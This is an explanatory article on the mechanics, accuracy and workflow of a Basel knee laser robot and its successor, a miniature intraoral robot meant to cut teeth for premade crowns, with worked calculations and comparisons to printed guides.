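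MARS and the Basel machine are both parallel robots, in which several chains of links hold the tool platform. An ordinary robot arm is a single chain, so each joint carries everything beyond it and adds to the total error. Several chains can share the load, which makes a small robot stiff and accurate but limits its reach.

Eugster, Patrick Weber and Rauter combined body mounting with a device that enters the body. The university first filed for a patent on 26 June 2017, and the American application followed as Eugster, Weber and Rauter (2020), *Medical endodevice*. It describes a long carrier, such as an endoscope, with a small positioning unit at its tip. The carrier only has to bring the unit roughly to the right place, because the unit then anchors itself to hard tissue and moves the tool precisely. Once the unit is anchored, the surgeon can uncouple it from the carrier so that a knock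 to the equipment outside the body doesn't disturb the cut.

The drawings show a laser in a knee, but the text also gives a tooth as an example of the anchor, the mouth as a place of use and a bur as a tool. A robot that sits on teeth and grinds one of them would therefore fit the general description. This is weak evidence that anyone was planning a dental robot in 2017, because applicants often list alternatives to keep a patent broad, and this one also mentions veins, the colon and the ear. The American patent, Eugster, Weber and Rauter (2023), *Medical endodevice*, followed on 4 April 2023.

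### Two legs and four sliding nuts

*A Parallel Robotic Mechanism for the Stabilization and Guidance of an Endoscope* (Eugster, Cattin and colleagues, 2018) presented a first, oversized version, 115 millimetres long. Cables running through sleeves pulled its sliders along precision rails with built-in sensors. This drive was hard to shrink because cables stretch, rub and wear at any size, a pulley can't be smaller than the tightest bend its cable tolerates, and the sensors did not come in the size the researchers needed. For the 2021 version, they replaced the cables with screws, which reduced the body to 17 millimetres long, 7.5 wide and 7.6 high.

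The body lies between two upright legs, which are pins 1 millimetre thick and 11.5 millimetres apart. Two screws run along each side of the body, one above the other, and each carries a nut that slides along it. An arm 3 millimetres long, hinged at both ends, joins each nut to the leg on that side. This makes four chains between the bone and the body, each with two free hinges and one motor-driven slide.

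Different combinations of nut movements produce two translations and one rotation, all in the plane of the bone surface:

- If all four nuts slide the same way, the body moves lengthwise.
- If the two nuts on the right move apart and the two on the left move together, the body shifts towards the right leg.
- If the pair on one side slides forward and the other pair slides back, the body turns.

The sideways movement follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Each pair of arms forms a triangle with the line of the screws, so the distance from that line to the leg is

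h = √(a² − (s/2)²)

where a is the length of an arm and s is the distance between the two nuts. With the prototype's dimensions and the body centred and straight, h is 1.85 millimetres on both sides and the nuts in each pair are 4.72 millimetres apart. To shift the body half a millimetre to the right, the right-hand nuts have to move out to 5.36 millimetres apart and the left-hand ones in to 3.73.

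Three movements would normally need only three motors, but the robot has a fourth because of its legs. While a leg is free, its two nuts can move it in two directions, so the robot could fold both legs against its body to pass through a small incision. It could also walk along the bone, holding on with one leg while it moves the other. From one position, the laser can reach only 34 square millimetres and cut a straight line of at most 9 millimetres. A standard implant needs about 150 millimetres of cuts, so Eugster and colleagues estimated that the robot would have to change position at least 17 times.

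Once both legs stand on the bone, the distance between them can't change, which leaves three independent movements instead of four. The motors then have to move together, because a nut that gets ahead of the others strains the mechanism. The controller sends the nuts to the next point on the path only when all four are within 0.1 millimetres of their intended positions.

### From the motor to the nut

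The motors are 25 millimetres across, far too big for the inside of a knee. Each one turns a flexible shaft, a bendable cable that carries rotation to the robot. The shafts are 325 millimetres long and 1.4 thick, and they consist of steel wire wound in coils that alternate between left and right. This lets them bend easily while resisting twist. At the far end, the shaft turns a leadscrew, the threaded rod that drives the nut. A guiding rod and the leg structure keep the nut from turning with the screw, so it slides along instead. The distance it covers is

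travel = lead × turns

where the lead is how far the nut advances in one turn. The prototype's screws have a lead of 0.25 millimetres, so four turns of the motor move a nut by 1 millimetre.

Eugster and colleagues found no commercial sensor small enough to measure the nuts directly. The controller calculates their positions from the motor angles, which is accurate only if the screw turns exactly as far as the motor. A shaft that twists under load makes the screw lag behind, and the nut stops short:

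position error = lead × twist ÷ 360°

For example, a lead of 0.5 millimetres and a twist of 30 degrees give an error of 0.5 × 30 ÷ 360, or about 0.04 millimetres. The researchers' own figures, a lead of 0.25 millimetres and a maximum twist of 20 degrees, give about 0.014 millimetres.

The screw thus converts a large error in angle into a small error in position. In a 2022 experiment, Eugster and colleagues turned the whole robot at the tip of an endoscope without a screw, by rotating the flexible bundle of shafts and fibre behind it. After a command to turn 100 degrees, the robot was 10 degrees off, and on the return it was 82 degrees off. If a shaft driving one of the robot's leadscrews lagged by 82 degrees, the nut would be less than 0.06 millimetres out of place.

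Twist is a form of compliance, the tendency of parts to bend, stretch or wind up under load. Friction between the shaft and its surroundings, or between the nut and its thread, makes twist worse because the motor has to turn harder and the shaft winds up further before the nut moves. Backlash is slack between parts. When the motor reverses, the screw has to turn through the gap in the thread before it pushes the nut the other way. Eugster and colleagues measured about 0.01 millimetres of play between screw and nut. A finer thread reduces the effect of twist but not the gap at the nut.

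The researchers used the twist, the play and the motor encoders' resolution to calculate an uncertainty of 0.02 millimetres at each nut. The geometry of the arms magnifies this to as much as 0.04 millimetres at the laser, not counting errors from badly made or loose parts.

### The path-following test

To measure the real error, Eugster and colleagues fixed the robot's legs in holes in a plate and ran it along a set path ten times, in alternating directions. The robot paused for two seconds at each of 33 checkpoints. Six cameras tracked reflective markers on the robot and the plate, and the measured distances between the fixed markers varied by no more than 0.017 millimetres from their average. On average, the robot was 0.069 millimetres from where it should have been, and the largest error was 0.176 millimetres. Both figures met the 0.25-millimetre target.

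The controller accepted a checkpoint only when the motor encoder readings placed the laser within 0.01 millimetres of it. Most of the measured error must therefore have arisen between the motors and the laser, where the controller could not detect it. Eugster and colleagues call their system closed-loop, but this is true only of the motors, because nothing corrected the position of the laser itself.

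The robot wavered regularly from side to side, probably because at least one leadscrew was turning off-centre. Differences between the two ends of the path suggested about 0.06 millimetres of backlash in the whole mechanism, six times the play the researchers had measured at the nut. With that value, the calculated uncertainty at the laser rises from 0.04 to 0.125 millimetres, much closer to the largest errors. Some of the slack came from wear, because the nut kept scraping metal off the brass screw. The researchers used brass because they could not buy such a thin threaded rod in any other metal.

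The mechanism positioned a laser accurately on a bench, but surgery would be harder. The robot carried a 4.5-milliwatt laser that only marked the spot, and it moved in free air with no tissue pressing on it. The researchers reset the tracked position to zero at the start of every run, so the results leave out any error in locating the robot on the bone. They also measured position only in the plane of movement, but the body tilted by up to 1 degree, which could shift the beam by another 0.05 millimetres on bone 3 millimetres below.

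The robot was also slow. It moved at no more than 1.6 millimetres per minute between checkpoints, because the researchers wanted to protect a fragile prototype and track it accurately. At that speed, a single pass along 150 millimetres of cuts would take more than an hour and a half, and a laser needs many passes. Eugster and colleagues estimated that surgery would require at least 1 millimetre per second, almost 40 times as fast. They expected to reach that speed with better parts and a different control method without losing much accuracy, but they had not tried it.

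### Getting the robot to the bone

The holes in the plate also gave the legs a firmer hold than a knee would. The researchers had considered using suction cups and inflatable balloons to grip bone without drilling into it. Tomooka's doctoral research, the subject of the University of Basel's *In Focus Yukiko Tomooka provides stable innovations*, was about an attachment that would let the robot hold on, change position and keep the laser steady.

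By 2022 the laboratory had also built the carrier. A commercial robot arm held an endoscope 8 millimetres across, made of seven rigid links, with the small robot at its tip. Eugster and colleagues planned for the endoscope to bring the robot to within 5 millimetres of its target. The robot would then grip the bone, and the flexible channel containing its shafts and fibre would push it clear of the endoscope, leaving only the channel connecting the robot and the endoscope.

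Tomooka, Rauter and colleagues (2022), in *Bending stiffness variability between a deployable robotic laser osteotome and its insertion*, measured how easily this connection bends. They moved a force sensor against the side of the robot in steps of 2 millimetres. With 17 millimetres of channel exposed, the connection was about four times softer than with 3 millimetres, which should help keep endoscope movements from disturbing the laser. Even with 3 millimetres exposed, a force of 1.2 newtons moved the robot sideways by 8 millimetres. An earlier study had found side forces of up to 5 newtons when researchers pushed a dummy endoscope into the knee of a donated body, so the connection was too soft for steering the robot into place. Some of the bending happened in the endoscope itself, so the channel may be stiffer than these figures suggest.

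The arm and endoscope together completed a movement like an insertion, again in open air. Outside cameras measured the endoscope's joints, a method that would not work inside a patient, and one joint was damaged during the experiments. The robot did not cut bone in any of these tests.

A dental robot avoids much of this difficulty. A dentist can place it by hand and fasten it to the teeth, which are hard and exposed. Eugster and colleagues had already mentioned braces on teeth as a possible attachment and dentistry as a possible use. The mouth also has more space than the knee. Based on outside dimensions, the MIR has about 32 times the volume of the knee robot's body, which leaves room for stronger parts.

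### From a laser to a bur

A bur brings back the cutting forces that the laser was meant to avoid, and their direction changes as the bur moves around the tooth. A laser robot still has to withstand some disturbance. The University of Basel's *Robotic endoscope for laser osteotomy/End-effector stabilization in minimally invasive surgery* mentions the thrust of a cooling jet and contact with nearby tissue. Jacobs reports forces of less than 5 newtons in the MIR's tests, well below the 21 newtons possible with mechanical bone tools.

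The effect of these forces on a screw drive would depend on whether the nut is moving. A thread as fine as the knee robot's normally locks itself, so pressure on the nut doesn't turn the screw, and the shaft takes little of the load while the nut is still. When the nut advances against the bur's push, the motor needs more torque and the shaft twists more than it would in free air.

Backlash is harder to correct during cutting, because the force on the bur can push the nut across the gap even though the motor hasn't moved. In free air, the controller can allow for the slack by turning the motor a little further after each reversal. With 0.06 millimetres of backlash, as in the knee robot, the bur could shift during cutting by about as much as the space a typical laboratory leaves between a crown and the tooth's walls.

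The supports also bend. A steel pin as thick as one of the knee robot's legs, 10 millimetres long and fixed at one end, would bend by about 0.17 millimetres under a sideways force of 5 newtons at its free end. The length and loading are illustrative, and two legs would share the force. Doubling the pin's thickness would reduce the bending to about 0.01 millimetres, because stiffness rises with the fourth power of thickness. The extra space in the mouth could therefore allow thicker legs that bend much less.

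The researchers planned to fire each laser pulse only when the encoders showed that the robot had reached the right point, so an error on the way there would leave no mark. A spinning bur removes whatever it touches, including between checkpoints, where the 2021 error figures don't apply. A bur also has to move down the side of the tooth, whereas repeated laser passes deepen a cut without the robot moving vertically. The knee robot moved only in a plane, so its mechanism would have needed changes to prepare a tooth.

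## The Zurich idea of making the crown before cutting the tooth

Basel's engineers had the knee robot as a starting point, and the purpose of the dental robot came from Ronald Jung, who directs the University of Zurich's Clinic of Reconstructive Dentistry. He wanted to reverse the usual order of work, so that the dentist would design, inspect and order the permanent crown before cutting the tooth to fit it.

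Jung told Dental Tribune that the aim was to change the whole process of restoring a tooth, not just the drilling. The same process would work for inlays (which fit inside a tooth), overlays (which cover its biting surface) and veneers. The dentist and patient could check the shape and colour of the finished piece before any cutting, which Jung thinks would give patients more confidence. They couldn't try it on, because it wouldn't fit until the tooth was cut.

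### Partners and funding

Innosuisse, the Swiss government's innovation agency, sponsored the project. The University of Basel's *Innosuisse Grant for Prof. Georg Rauter* names the recipients as Rauter, Jung and Christian Rähle, chief technology officer of the dental implant maker Camlog. It gives a start date of May 2023 and a budget of more than 2 million Swiss francs, enough to open a new doctoral position. The budget is for the whole project, so it may include money from Camlog as well as Innosuisse.

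Rauter's BIROMED-Lab in Basel developed the robot. Nyfeler reports that Yukiko Tomooka, Murali Karnam and Carina Schmidt worked on it there. Jung's clinic, where Jenni Hjerppe and Marc Balmer joined the team, contributed the dentistry. The clinic also measured how far 100 patients could open their mouths, which helped set the robot's maximum size. Manuela Eugster, who had helped invent the knee robot in Basel, now leads the Neuro Robotics Group in Bern. The University of Basel's project page, *Miniature Intraoral Robot (MIR) Performing Minimal-invasive Personalized Precision Dentistry*, lists her group as supporting the other three partners. The universities name Camlog as a partner but don't describe its technical contribution.

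Two smaller projects grew out of the main one in 2024. The University of Basel advertised a student project on planning the robot's cutting paths and making the robot follow them, and the advertisement also named the University of Applied Sciences and Arts Northwestern Switzerland. Rauter and Tomooka had a separate federal grant from October 2024 to January 2025 to study how the robot's structure bends and vibrates, according to the University of Basel's *Structural and modal analysis of the novel miniature intraoral robot*.

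According to the project page, the clinical goal is for the dentist to be able to insert, immediately after the cutting, a restoration that has already been made. In 2026, Jung still described this as something later versions of the robot should make possible.

### Counting the visits

The table covers a patient whose dentist finds the damage at a routine check-up. The last column shows the best case of the universities' plan, in which the dentist scans the teeth at that check-up and the tooth needs no other treatment first.

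| | Conventional crown | Same-day milled crown | Planned robot workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-up | Dentist finds the damage | Dentist finds the damage | Dentist finds the damage, scans the teeth, plans the cut and orders the crown and splint |
| First treatment visit | Dentist cuts the tooth, takes an impression or scan and fits a temporary crown | Dentist cuts and scans the tooth, mills the crown and cements it | Robot cuts the tooth and the dentist cements the crown |
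| Second treatment visit | Dentist removes the temporary crown and cements the permanent one | None | None |
| Wait between cutting and permanent crown | Until the laboratory delivers, often weeks | While the machine mills the crown | None |

With the robot, the patient would need one fewer visit than in conventional treatment and no temporary crown. The laboratory would take as long as before to make the crown, but the patient would wait with an uncut tooth. This is more comfortable than wearing a temporary crown, though any decay would stay in the tooth for longer.

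Same-day milling already needs only one treatment visit and no temporary crown, so the robot can't improve on it in those respects, but it could remove the wait for milling in the middle of the appointment. ROE Dental Lab's *Crown Workflow* puts the whole same-day procedure at a few hours. *The Microscopic and Digital One-Day-Dentistry Concept* (Shakibaie, Blatz and Abdulqader, 2025) describes a version in which the dentist works under a microscope, also without a temporary crown. With the robot, the dentist would have to fit the splint, attach the robot and change its bur partway through. The appointment would be shorter only if these steps and the robot's cutting took less time than cutting by hand and milling. The practice would need a robot but not its own milling machine, since a laboratory could make the crown in advance.

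The new route also takes as many visits as the conventional one if the scan needs its own appointment, as it did for SARP's patients in Colombia. Decay can have the same effect, because the MIR only shapes the tooth and doesn't remove decay, though Jung mentions this as a possible future use. If the dentist cleans and fills the tooth at one visit, scans it and orders the crown, and the robot cuts it at the next, the patient makes two treatment visits, the same as today, and avoids only the temporary crown.

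Press reports differ on how many visits would remain. *Mini robot developed for crown preparation*, on the British site Dentistry.co.uk, suggests that one visit could be enough and says the developers consider the second unnecessary. TechSpot's *Tiny robot could help dentists prepare crowns* mentions only a reduction in appointments, and SWI swissinfo.ch wrote that the dentist could order the crown sooner. The universities promise fewer appointments but give no number.

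Basel's wording may have caused some of the confusion. Jacobs first uses "first appointment" for the visit when a dentist cuts the tooth in ordinary treatment, and later for the visit when the dentist would scan the tooth and order the crown. The second use makes most sense if the scan happens at the check-up. Doing everything in one visit would mean milling the crown and printing the splint while the patient waited, which would lose the time saved over same-day milling.

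### Why a premade crown needs an accurate cut

When a dentist cuts the tooth first and leaves a wall 0.1 millimetres too thick, the scan includes the extra material and the crown is made wider inside to match. A premade crown is made to match the plan, so it fits less accurately if the cut tooth differs from that plan.

The slope of the walls magnifies some of these errors. Suppose the bur leaves the walls too thick by a uniform amount e, measured at right angles to the wall, and the crown's designer has left a space s for cement. If e is smaller than s, the crown still goes all the way down, but the cement layer is thinner than planned. If e is larger, the crown jams against the walls before its edge reaches the finish line.

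How far up it stops depends on the taper, α. Raising the crown by a height h moves its sloping inner surface away from the wall by h × sin α. The crown comes to rest at the height where this movement makes up for the missing space:

h × sin α = e − s

h = (e − s) ÷ sin α

If the walls are 0.10 millimetres too thick and the cement space is 0.05 millimetres, the crown has 0.05 millimetres too little room at the walls. With a taper of 6 degrees, h is 0.05 ÷ 0.1045, so the crown sits about 0.48 millimetres too high.

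The same cut would leave the crown 0.36 millimetres too high with a taper of 8 degrees, and 0.21 millimetres too high with a taper of 14 degrees. A bad cut therefore raises the crown most on steep walls, which are also the ones that hold it best. A larger taper would reduce the error but require removing more of the tooth.

Carter and Wilson (1996), in *The effect of die spacing on crown retention*, measured a lift of about this size on real teeth. They prepared ten extracted molars to a standard shape and made five stone models of each. They coated the models with zero to eight layers of spacer, which makes the finished crown slightly roomier, and made a crown on each model. After cementing, the crowns made without spacer sat 547 micrometres too high on average, compared with 38 micrometres for those made with eight layers. The crowns had been made to fit these teeth, so the lift probably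 came from the cement taking up space between crown and tooth. With a taper of 6 degrees, a shortage of 57 micrometres of space at the walls would be enough to cause a lift of 547 micrometres.

#### Uneven errors

The formula assumes the same excess on every wall, which is the worst case for a given thickness, but real errors are uneven. If the robot sits 0.1 millimetres too far to one side, one wall comes out too thick and the opposite wall too thin by the same amount. The crown can then go all the way down, but it sits 0.1 millimetres off to the side. It may press on the next tooth, and its edge sticks out past the surface of the root on one side. The American College of Prosthodontists' *The Use of Dental Radiographs in Evaluation of Prosthetic Margins* links such overhanging edges to inflamed gums. A high spot on one wall could instead tilt the crown or keep it from going all the way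 down.

Errors in height aren't magnified. If the top of the tooth is 0.1 millimetres higher than the crown has room for, the crown sits 0.1 millimetres too high. The larger cement space over the top also lets a premade crown tolerate more error there. The finish line has no such allowance, so a ledge cut 0.1 millimetres too low leaves a 0.1-millimetre gap under an otherwise well-seated crown.

#### Cutting too deep

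A cut that is too deep leaves too much room for cement. If the walls in the earlier example were 0.10 millimetres too thin instead of too thick, the crown would go down easily, but the cement layer would be 0.15 millimetres thick instead of 0.05. *Vertical Marginal Discrepancy of a Monolithic Zirconia Crown with Different Cement Spaces* warns that a wide space may let in leakage and loosen the crown. A thick layer can also weaken a ceramic crown because the cement is less stiff than the ceramic, which concentrates stress where the two meet (*Influence of spacer and milling strategy on CAD/CAM ceramic crown fit*).

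More space doesn't always weaken a crown's hold, however. In Carter and Wilson's experiment, the force needed to pull off a cemented crown rose from 250 newtons without spacer to 375 with eight layers, perhaps because the crowns with more space had gone further down. A designer could therefore give a premade crown a little extra space as a safety margin. With a space of 0.10 millimetres instead of 0.05, the crown in the first example would have gone all the way down. However, the extra space would make the cement layer thicker wherever the robot cut correctly.

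Planning slightly shallow cuts would add another safety margin, but finishing them by hand would bring back some of the variation the robot is meant to remove.

### How much of a gap is too much

Studies of crowns commonly treat a marginal gap of up to 0.12 millimetres as acceptable. A crown sitting 0.48 millimetres too high would have a gap four times that size. At a taper of 6 degrees, the crown would stay within the limit only if the walls were no more than 0.0125 millimetres thicker than the cement space allows. With a cement space of 0.05 millimetres, the walls could be at most about 0.06 millimetres too thick.

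Even that is generous, because crowns made for the tooth as cut have gaps too. *Effects of Computer-Aided Manufacturing Technology on Precision of Clinical Metal-Free Restorations* reports average gaps of 58.5 to 87.2 micrometres for four kinds of crown. Crowns from Cerec, a system for milling in the dental practice, averaged 72.3. If a premade crown started with a gap that large and any seating error added to it, 48 micrometres would be left for that error. At 6 degrees, walls only 5 micrometres thicker than the cement space allows would use that up. So in practice the excess has to stay within the cement space.

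Jacobs gives the MIR's positional error as less than 0.2 millimetres. This number can't go directly into the formula because it describes the position of the bur rather than the thickness of a wall. Still, 0.2 millimetres is well above the few hundredths of a millimetre that a premade crown seems to require.

The 120-micrometre limit has a weaker basis than its wide use suggests. It comes from McLean and von Fraunhofer, who studied 1,000 restorations over more than five years. According to *Effects of Computer-Aided Manufacturing Technology*, they found that gaps of about 100 micrometres caused no clinical problems and set the maximum at 120. Others have proposed 50 micrometres, or even 25 to 40, which dentists rarely achieve in patients. In *Evaluation of the marginal and internal gaps in 3D-printed interim crowns*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) still use 120 as their threshold, but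 attribute it to opinions from the 1970s and prefer about 80 for long-term crowns.

The American College of Prosthodontists says that no conclusive guideline exists. Larger gaps seem to go with more new decay, but researchers have studied this link closely only for fillings. *Marginal and internal fit of full ceramic crowns milled using CADCAM systems* cites laboratory studies that found no relation between gap and leakage, even for gaps of up to 831 micrometres, and another study that found a strong relation between poor edges and inflamed gums. It also reports that experienced dentists accepted some gaps as large as 455 micrometres and rejected others as small as 117.

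A crown that misses the limit by a few micrometres therefore hasn't necessarily failed. But the half-millimetre lift in the example is larger than any gap those dentists accepted, and the patient would probably notice it at once, because the crown would hit the opposite tooth before the other teeth met.

### Cutting to a plan with a printed guide

A dentist can also follow a digital plan by hand, using a guide that fits over the teeth and limits where the bur can go. Such guides cost far less than a robot, and dentists have used them with premade restorations. *Schablone zur computergestützten Zahnpräparation und vorgefertigte Restauration* ("Template for computer-aided tooth preparation and prefabricated restoration", 2020) describes a workflow very close to Jung's. The dentist designs the cut on a computer, then the guide, and then a matching restoration, and all of them are ready before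 the patient comes in for the drilling.

A commercial system called FirstFit works the same way. The dentist takes an impression or scan at the first visit and later approves the proposed design. At the second visit, the dentist uses a special drill with a disk that runs in grooves on the printed guides, then seats the finished restoration. Dental Product Shopper's *Case Presentation* promises an end to temporary crowns without a major investment. It is more promotion than evidence, since one of the dentists involved, Dr. Tahmasebi, manages FirstFit's clinical education. But it shows that dentists can eliminate the temporary crown and the extra visit, as the MIR is meant to do, without using a robot.

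It is still unclear whether hand-held drills and guides are accurate enough. *3D evaluation of accuracy of tooth preparation for laminate veneers* (2020) tested rigid metal guides on upper front teeth. The planned depth was 0.5 millimetres. Dentists using the guides cut 0.547 millimetres on average, compared with 0.599 for those using burs designed to control depth. The guides halved the average error and made the depth more consistent. These results may not apply to crowns, because a veneer covers mainly the front of a tooth, while a crown has to slide down over walls on every side.

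In *Comparing Digital Reduction Guides and Free‐Hand Techniques for Predoctoral Crown Preparation Accuracy*, Shi, Xu and Wei (2026) had 25 dental students prepare the same model front tooth twice, once freehand and once with a three-part printed guide. A blinded examiner scored the results on 11 criteria. The guide raised the average score by 1.12 points, reduced the time by 17 per cent and improved the scores of 64 per cent of the students. Guides may help beginners more than experienced dentists, whom the study did not include. In *A 3D‐Printed Guide for Controlled Tooth Reduction in Conservative Esthetic Restorations*, Rojas‐Rueda, Floriani and colleagues (2026) describe a newer design with openings at three heights on the tooth, but they report only a single case, which can't show how accurate the design is.

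A randomised trial in Hefei, China, came closest to testing the idea of a premade crown in patients. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAD/CAM-Guided Vs. Manual Crown Preparation in Fixed Prosthodontics*, treated 60 people who needed a crown on a lower premolar. The same junior dentist prepared every tooth. For half the patients, the dentist cut the tooth by hand and scanned it, and software marked the undercuts and the places where too much material remained. The team then printed a crown-shaped guide whose openings let the bur reach only those places. They made the permanent crown at the same time, before the dentist had finished cutting. For the other half, the dentist corrected the tooth by eye, and the team made the crown afterwards.

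The marginal gap averaged 124 micrometres with the guide and 122 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The crowns made before the last cuts therefore fitted about as well as those made after them. This supports Jung's idea only partly, because most of the cutting came before the scan and the guide was used only for the rest.

Treatment took 45 minutes with the guide and 69 without. Teeth prepared with the guide were no closer to the ideal shape, with an RMS deviation of 139 micrometres against 141 without it, although one passage of the paper's discussion refers to superior accuracy. Both groups' averages exceeded the 120-micrometre limit, but 28 of the 30 patients treated with the guide and 27 of the 30 treated without it had no complications after a year. A year is too short to rule out slow decay under the crown.

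A robot would have to be better than these guides to justify its cost. Fang and colleagues' robot arm outperformed a step-by-step guide, but neither would be good enough for a premade crown if much of the error were excess material on the walls.

### Decay that the plan missed

An intraoral scan captures only the outside of the teeth, and an X-ray gives a flat picture in which decay can be hard to judge. A dentist may therefore find, after drilling begins, that less sound tooth remains than expected. A dentist who cuts first can still change the plan before the crown is made. *New approach to expedite the delivery of the final crowns*, a pilot study of teeth that needed surgery to expose more of their length, shows an upper molar that was found to be missing its back wall when the first cuts were made. The dentist finished the preparation, exposed more of the tooth and only then scanned it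 and designed the crown.

With a premade crown, the consequences of decay depend on where it is. The crown has to match only the outer shape of the prepared tooth, so if the dentist finds decay deeper inside, they may be able to remove it and fill the hole up to the planned surface. Decay below the finish line is a bigger problem because the edge of the crown then has to sit lower, and the premade crown is too short. If the decay has reached the pulp, the tooth may need root canal treatment before any crown.

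The safest order is to remove the decay and fill the tooth before the scan, but this adds back the visit that the robot might have saved. Teeth that already have a sound filling, or that need a crown because they are worn, would suit the plan better. Jung wants the eventual system to combine scans with X-ray data, and Perceptive's OCT scanner has a similar purpose, but a dentist would still need to check what the drill uncovers.

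If the premade crown is unusable, the dentist can scan the cut tooth and order another, as happened with SARP's sixth patient. The patient then makes at least as many visits as before, and someone has to pay for two crowns.

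## How the dental robot is built and controlled

Jung's plan requires a machine that sits inside the mouth and moves a bur around a tooth, so the distance between a patient's jaws limited what the engineers could build.

### Room at the back of the mouth

The lower jaw swings on joints just in front of the ears, so the mouth opens less at the back teeth than at the front. In *A Patient-Specific Digital Twin Model for Haptic-Based Dental Simulation*, Constantin, Pantea and colleagues (2026) measured one patient who could open her mouth about 55 millimetres at the front teeth but only about 30 at the first molars.

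Jung told Dental Tribune that the opening at the back teeth may be as small as 16 to 17 millimetres. The team found little data on this part of the mouth when the project started, so his clinic measured its 100 patients. Jung gave no average. For comparison, a study of implant surgery, which also needs room for long drills, measured the maximum opening of 90 adults at three places in the mouth (Gargallo-Albiol, Ortega-Martínez and colleagues, 2024, *Mouth opening limitation and influence of age and surgical location*).

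The MIR prototype is 43 millimetres long, 26.4 wide and 27.6 tall, according to HotHardware. The table compares that height with the mouth openings in the implant study. The last two columns are estimates that assume openings follow a bell curve and the robot's full height has to fit between the jaws. The final column allows another 3 millimetres for the splint (the custom-made piece that holds the robot on the teeth) and some clearance.

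| Place | Average opening (mm) | Standard deviation (mm) | Adults with at least 27.6 mm | Adults with at least 30.6 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front teeth | 46.3 | 7.7 | 99% | 98% |
| Premolars | 36.8 | 5.9 | 94% | 85% |
| Molars | 31.0 | 5.4 | 73% | 53% |

On these assumptions, the prototype would fit over the molars of roughly half to three quarters of adults. The share would be lower among older patients, because Gargallo-Albiol and colleagues found that the opening at the molars shrinks by an average of 0.08 millimetres per year of age, or about 3 millimetres between the ages of 30 and 70. Also, few patients could comfortably hold their mouths fully open for a whole treatment.

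Jung's figure of 16 to 17 millimetres probably refers to the smallest mouth openings in the Zurich study. If those patients resembled the ones in the table, the smallest opening among 100 of them would be about 17 millimetres.

The robot's full height may not have to fit between the jaws, because part of its body could sit beside the teeth, next to the cheek or tongue. The universities' announcements don't specify how much. In a patient with an opening of 16.5 millimetres, at least 11 millimetres of the robot would have to sit beside the teeth, which is more than the visible height of most molars. The prototype therefore probably wouldn't fit over a back tooth in patients whose mouths open the least, although Tomooka, in Jacobs's announcement, calls it small enough to fit comfortably into an open mouth. Premolars and front teeth would be easier to treat. SARP has a similar limit. Its patients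 had to open their mouths at least 45 millimetres, or about 30 at the molars if the team measured at the front teeth.

The robot is 43 millimetres long, about the length of the row of teeth from the canine to the second molar, and more than twice as wide as a molar. It would push aside the tongue and cheek. Basel's photographs show it in a plastic model patient, which can't be used to test how well a person would tolerate that.

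### What the laboratory wanted to build

The BIROMED-Lab's advertisements for student projects list many of the design requirements. These are aims, and the finished prototype may not meet them all.

#### A fast bur in a small space

One project, due to start in November 2023, was to design a mechanism that would turn the bur 200,000 to 450,000 times a minute. The University of Basel's advertisement for the project, *Miniature milling mechanism for an intraoral robot* (2023), describes the main difficulty as getting high torque, or turning force, from a mechanism small enough for the robot.

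Spinning the bur faster reduces the force on the tooth, because each turn removes less material. If the robot moves the bur forward at 1 millimetre per second, the bur advances 0.3 micrometres per turn at 200,000 turns a minute. At 20,000 turns a minute it advances 3 micrometres per turn, so it cuts ten times as much material on each turn.

But a fast bur also needs power. If the tooth resists the edge of a bur 1 millimetre wide with a force of 1 newton, the mechanism has to supply a torque of 0.5 newton-millimetres. The power is

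power = torque × 2π × turns per second

which comes to about 10 watts at 200,000 turns a minute and 24 watts at 450,000. That is a lot for a motor small enough to share a cork-sized device with the machinery that moves the bur.

The prototype seems to use a dental handpiece, the part of an ordinary dental drill that holds and turns the bur. Jung mentions one when describing how the bur is assembled with the robot. The universities' announcements don't specify the bur's speed or whether the student project contributed to the design.

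#### Four movements

By 2024 the design was a parallel robot with four degrees of freedom, according to the University of Basel's call for a student to plan the cutting paths. It could slide in three directions and rotate about one axis, so it had the up-and-down movement that the knee robot lacked.

The advertisement doesn't specify the axis of the turn. Turning about the bur's own axis wouldn't change the cut, but it could move the handpiece away from the cheek, as the software in *Coverage Planning for Robotic Tooth Preparation in Densely Constrained Environments* does. Turning about a horizontal axis would tilt the bur, which could help it reach a leaning tooth. The 2026 announcements don't state how many movements the finished prototype has, but the prototype needs at least the three sliding movements to cut the top and sides of a tooth as described there.

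The student also had to plan paths that avoided singularities, which are positions in which a robot loses control of one direction of movement. Either the motors can't move the tool in that direction, or they can't hold it still when something pushes it.

In the knee robot, for example, two 3-millimetre arms on each side join the leg to two sliding nuts, and the distance between the nuts sets the distance between the body and the leg. When the nuts are 4.72 millimetres apart, moving them another 0.02 millimetres apart brings the body 0.013 millimetres closer to the leg. At 5.9 millimetres, where the arms are almost in line, the same movement brings the body 0.057 millimetres closer, so any slack in the nuts causes more than four times as much error. At 6 millimetres the arms form a straight line, and that pair can no longer resist a sideways push, even with the motors locked.

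The dental robot's arms may be arranged differently, but every parallel robot that has singularities must stay well away from them, so its usable space is smaller than its full reach. Even coming close to a singularity could spoil the cut, because the bur meets a sideways force all the way around the tooth.

The paths also had to be smooth, because a sudden change of direction jolts the mechanism and can make it vibrate. The bur also causes vibration. At the speeds the laboratory wanted, it turns between 3,333 and 7,500 times a second. If this rate matches a natural frequency of the robot's structure, small vibrations can build up and leave waves in the cut surface. The University of Basel lists modal analysis, the standard way to find natural frequencies, as part of Rauter and Tomooka's separate project on the structure.

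#### How hard to cut

The University of Basel's *Deriving Milling Parameters for Teeth* describes another student project, meant to find settings that would cut a tooth without hurting the patient. The student would vary the bur's speed, the depth and height of each cut, and the feed rate (how fast the bur moves forward). Sensors on an industrial milling machine would measure the heat and force while it cut real teeth.

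Gentler settings make the cutting slower. For example, taking 2 millimetres off a tooth whose top measures 10 by 10 millimetres means removing 200 cubic millimetres. A bur that clears a strip 3 millimetres wide and 0.5 deep at 1 millimetre per second would need a little over two minutes, not counting time moving between strips. Halving the depth would reduce the force but double the time. Friction also produces heat, which can injure the pulp, so dental drills spray water on the tooth.

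The announcements don't include the settings the researchers chose for the robot. The only robot tests they report were on resin and ceramic, so it isn't clear whether the planned work on real teeth took place.

Camlog took part in the engineering. The two advertisements about cutting paths and settings list its employee Raphael Mohler among the group leaders. According to the publication details accompanying Jacobs's article, he also co-wrote the 2026 research paper on the robot with nine others.

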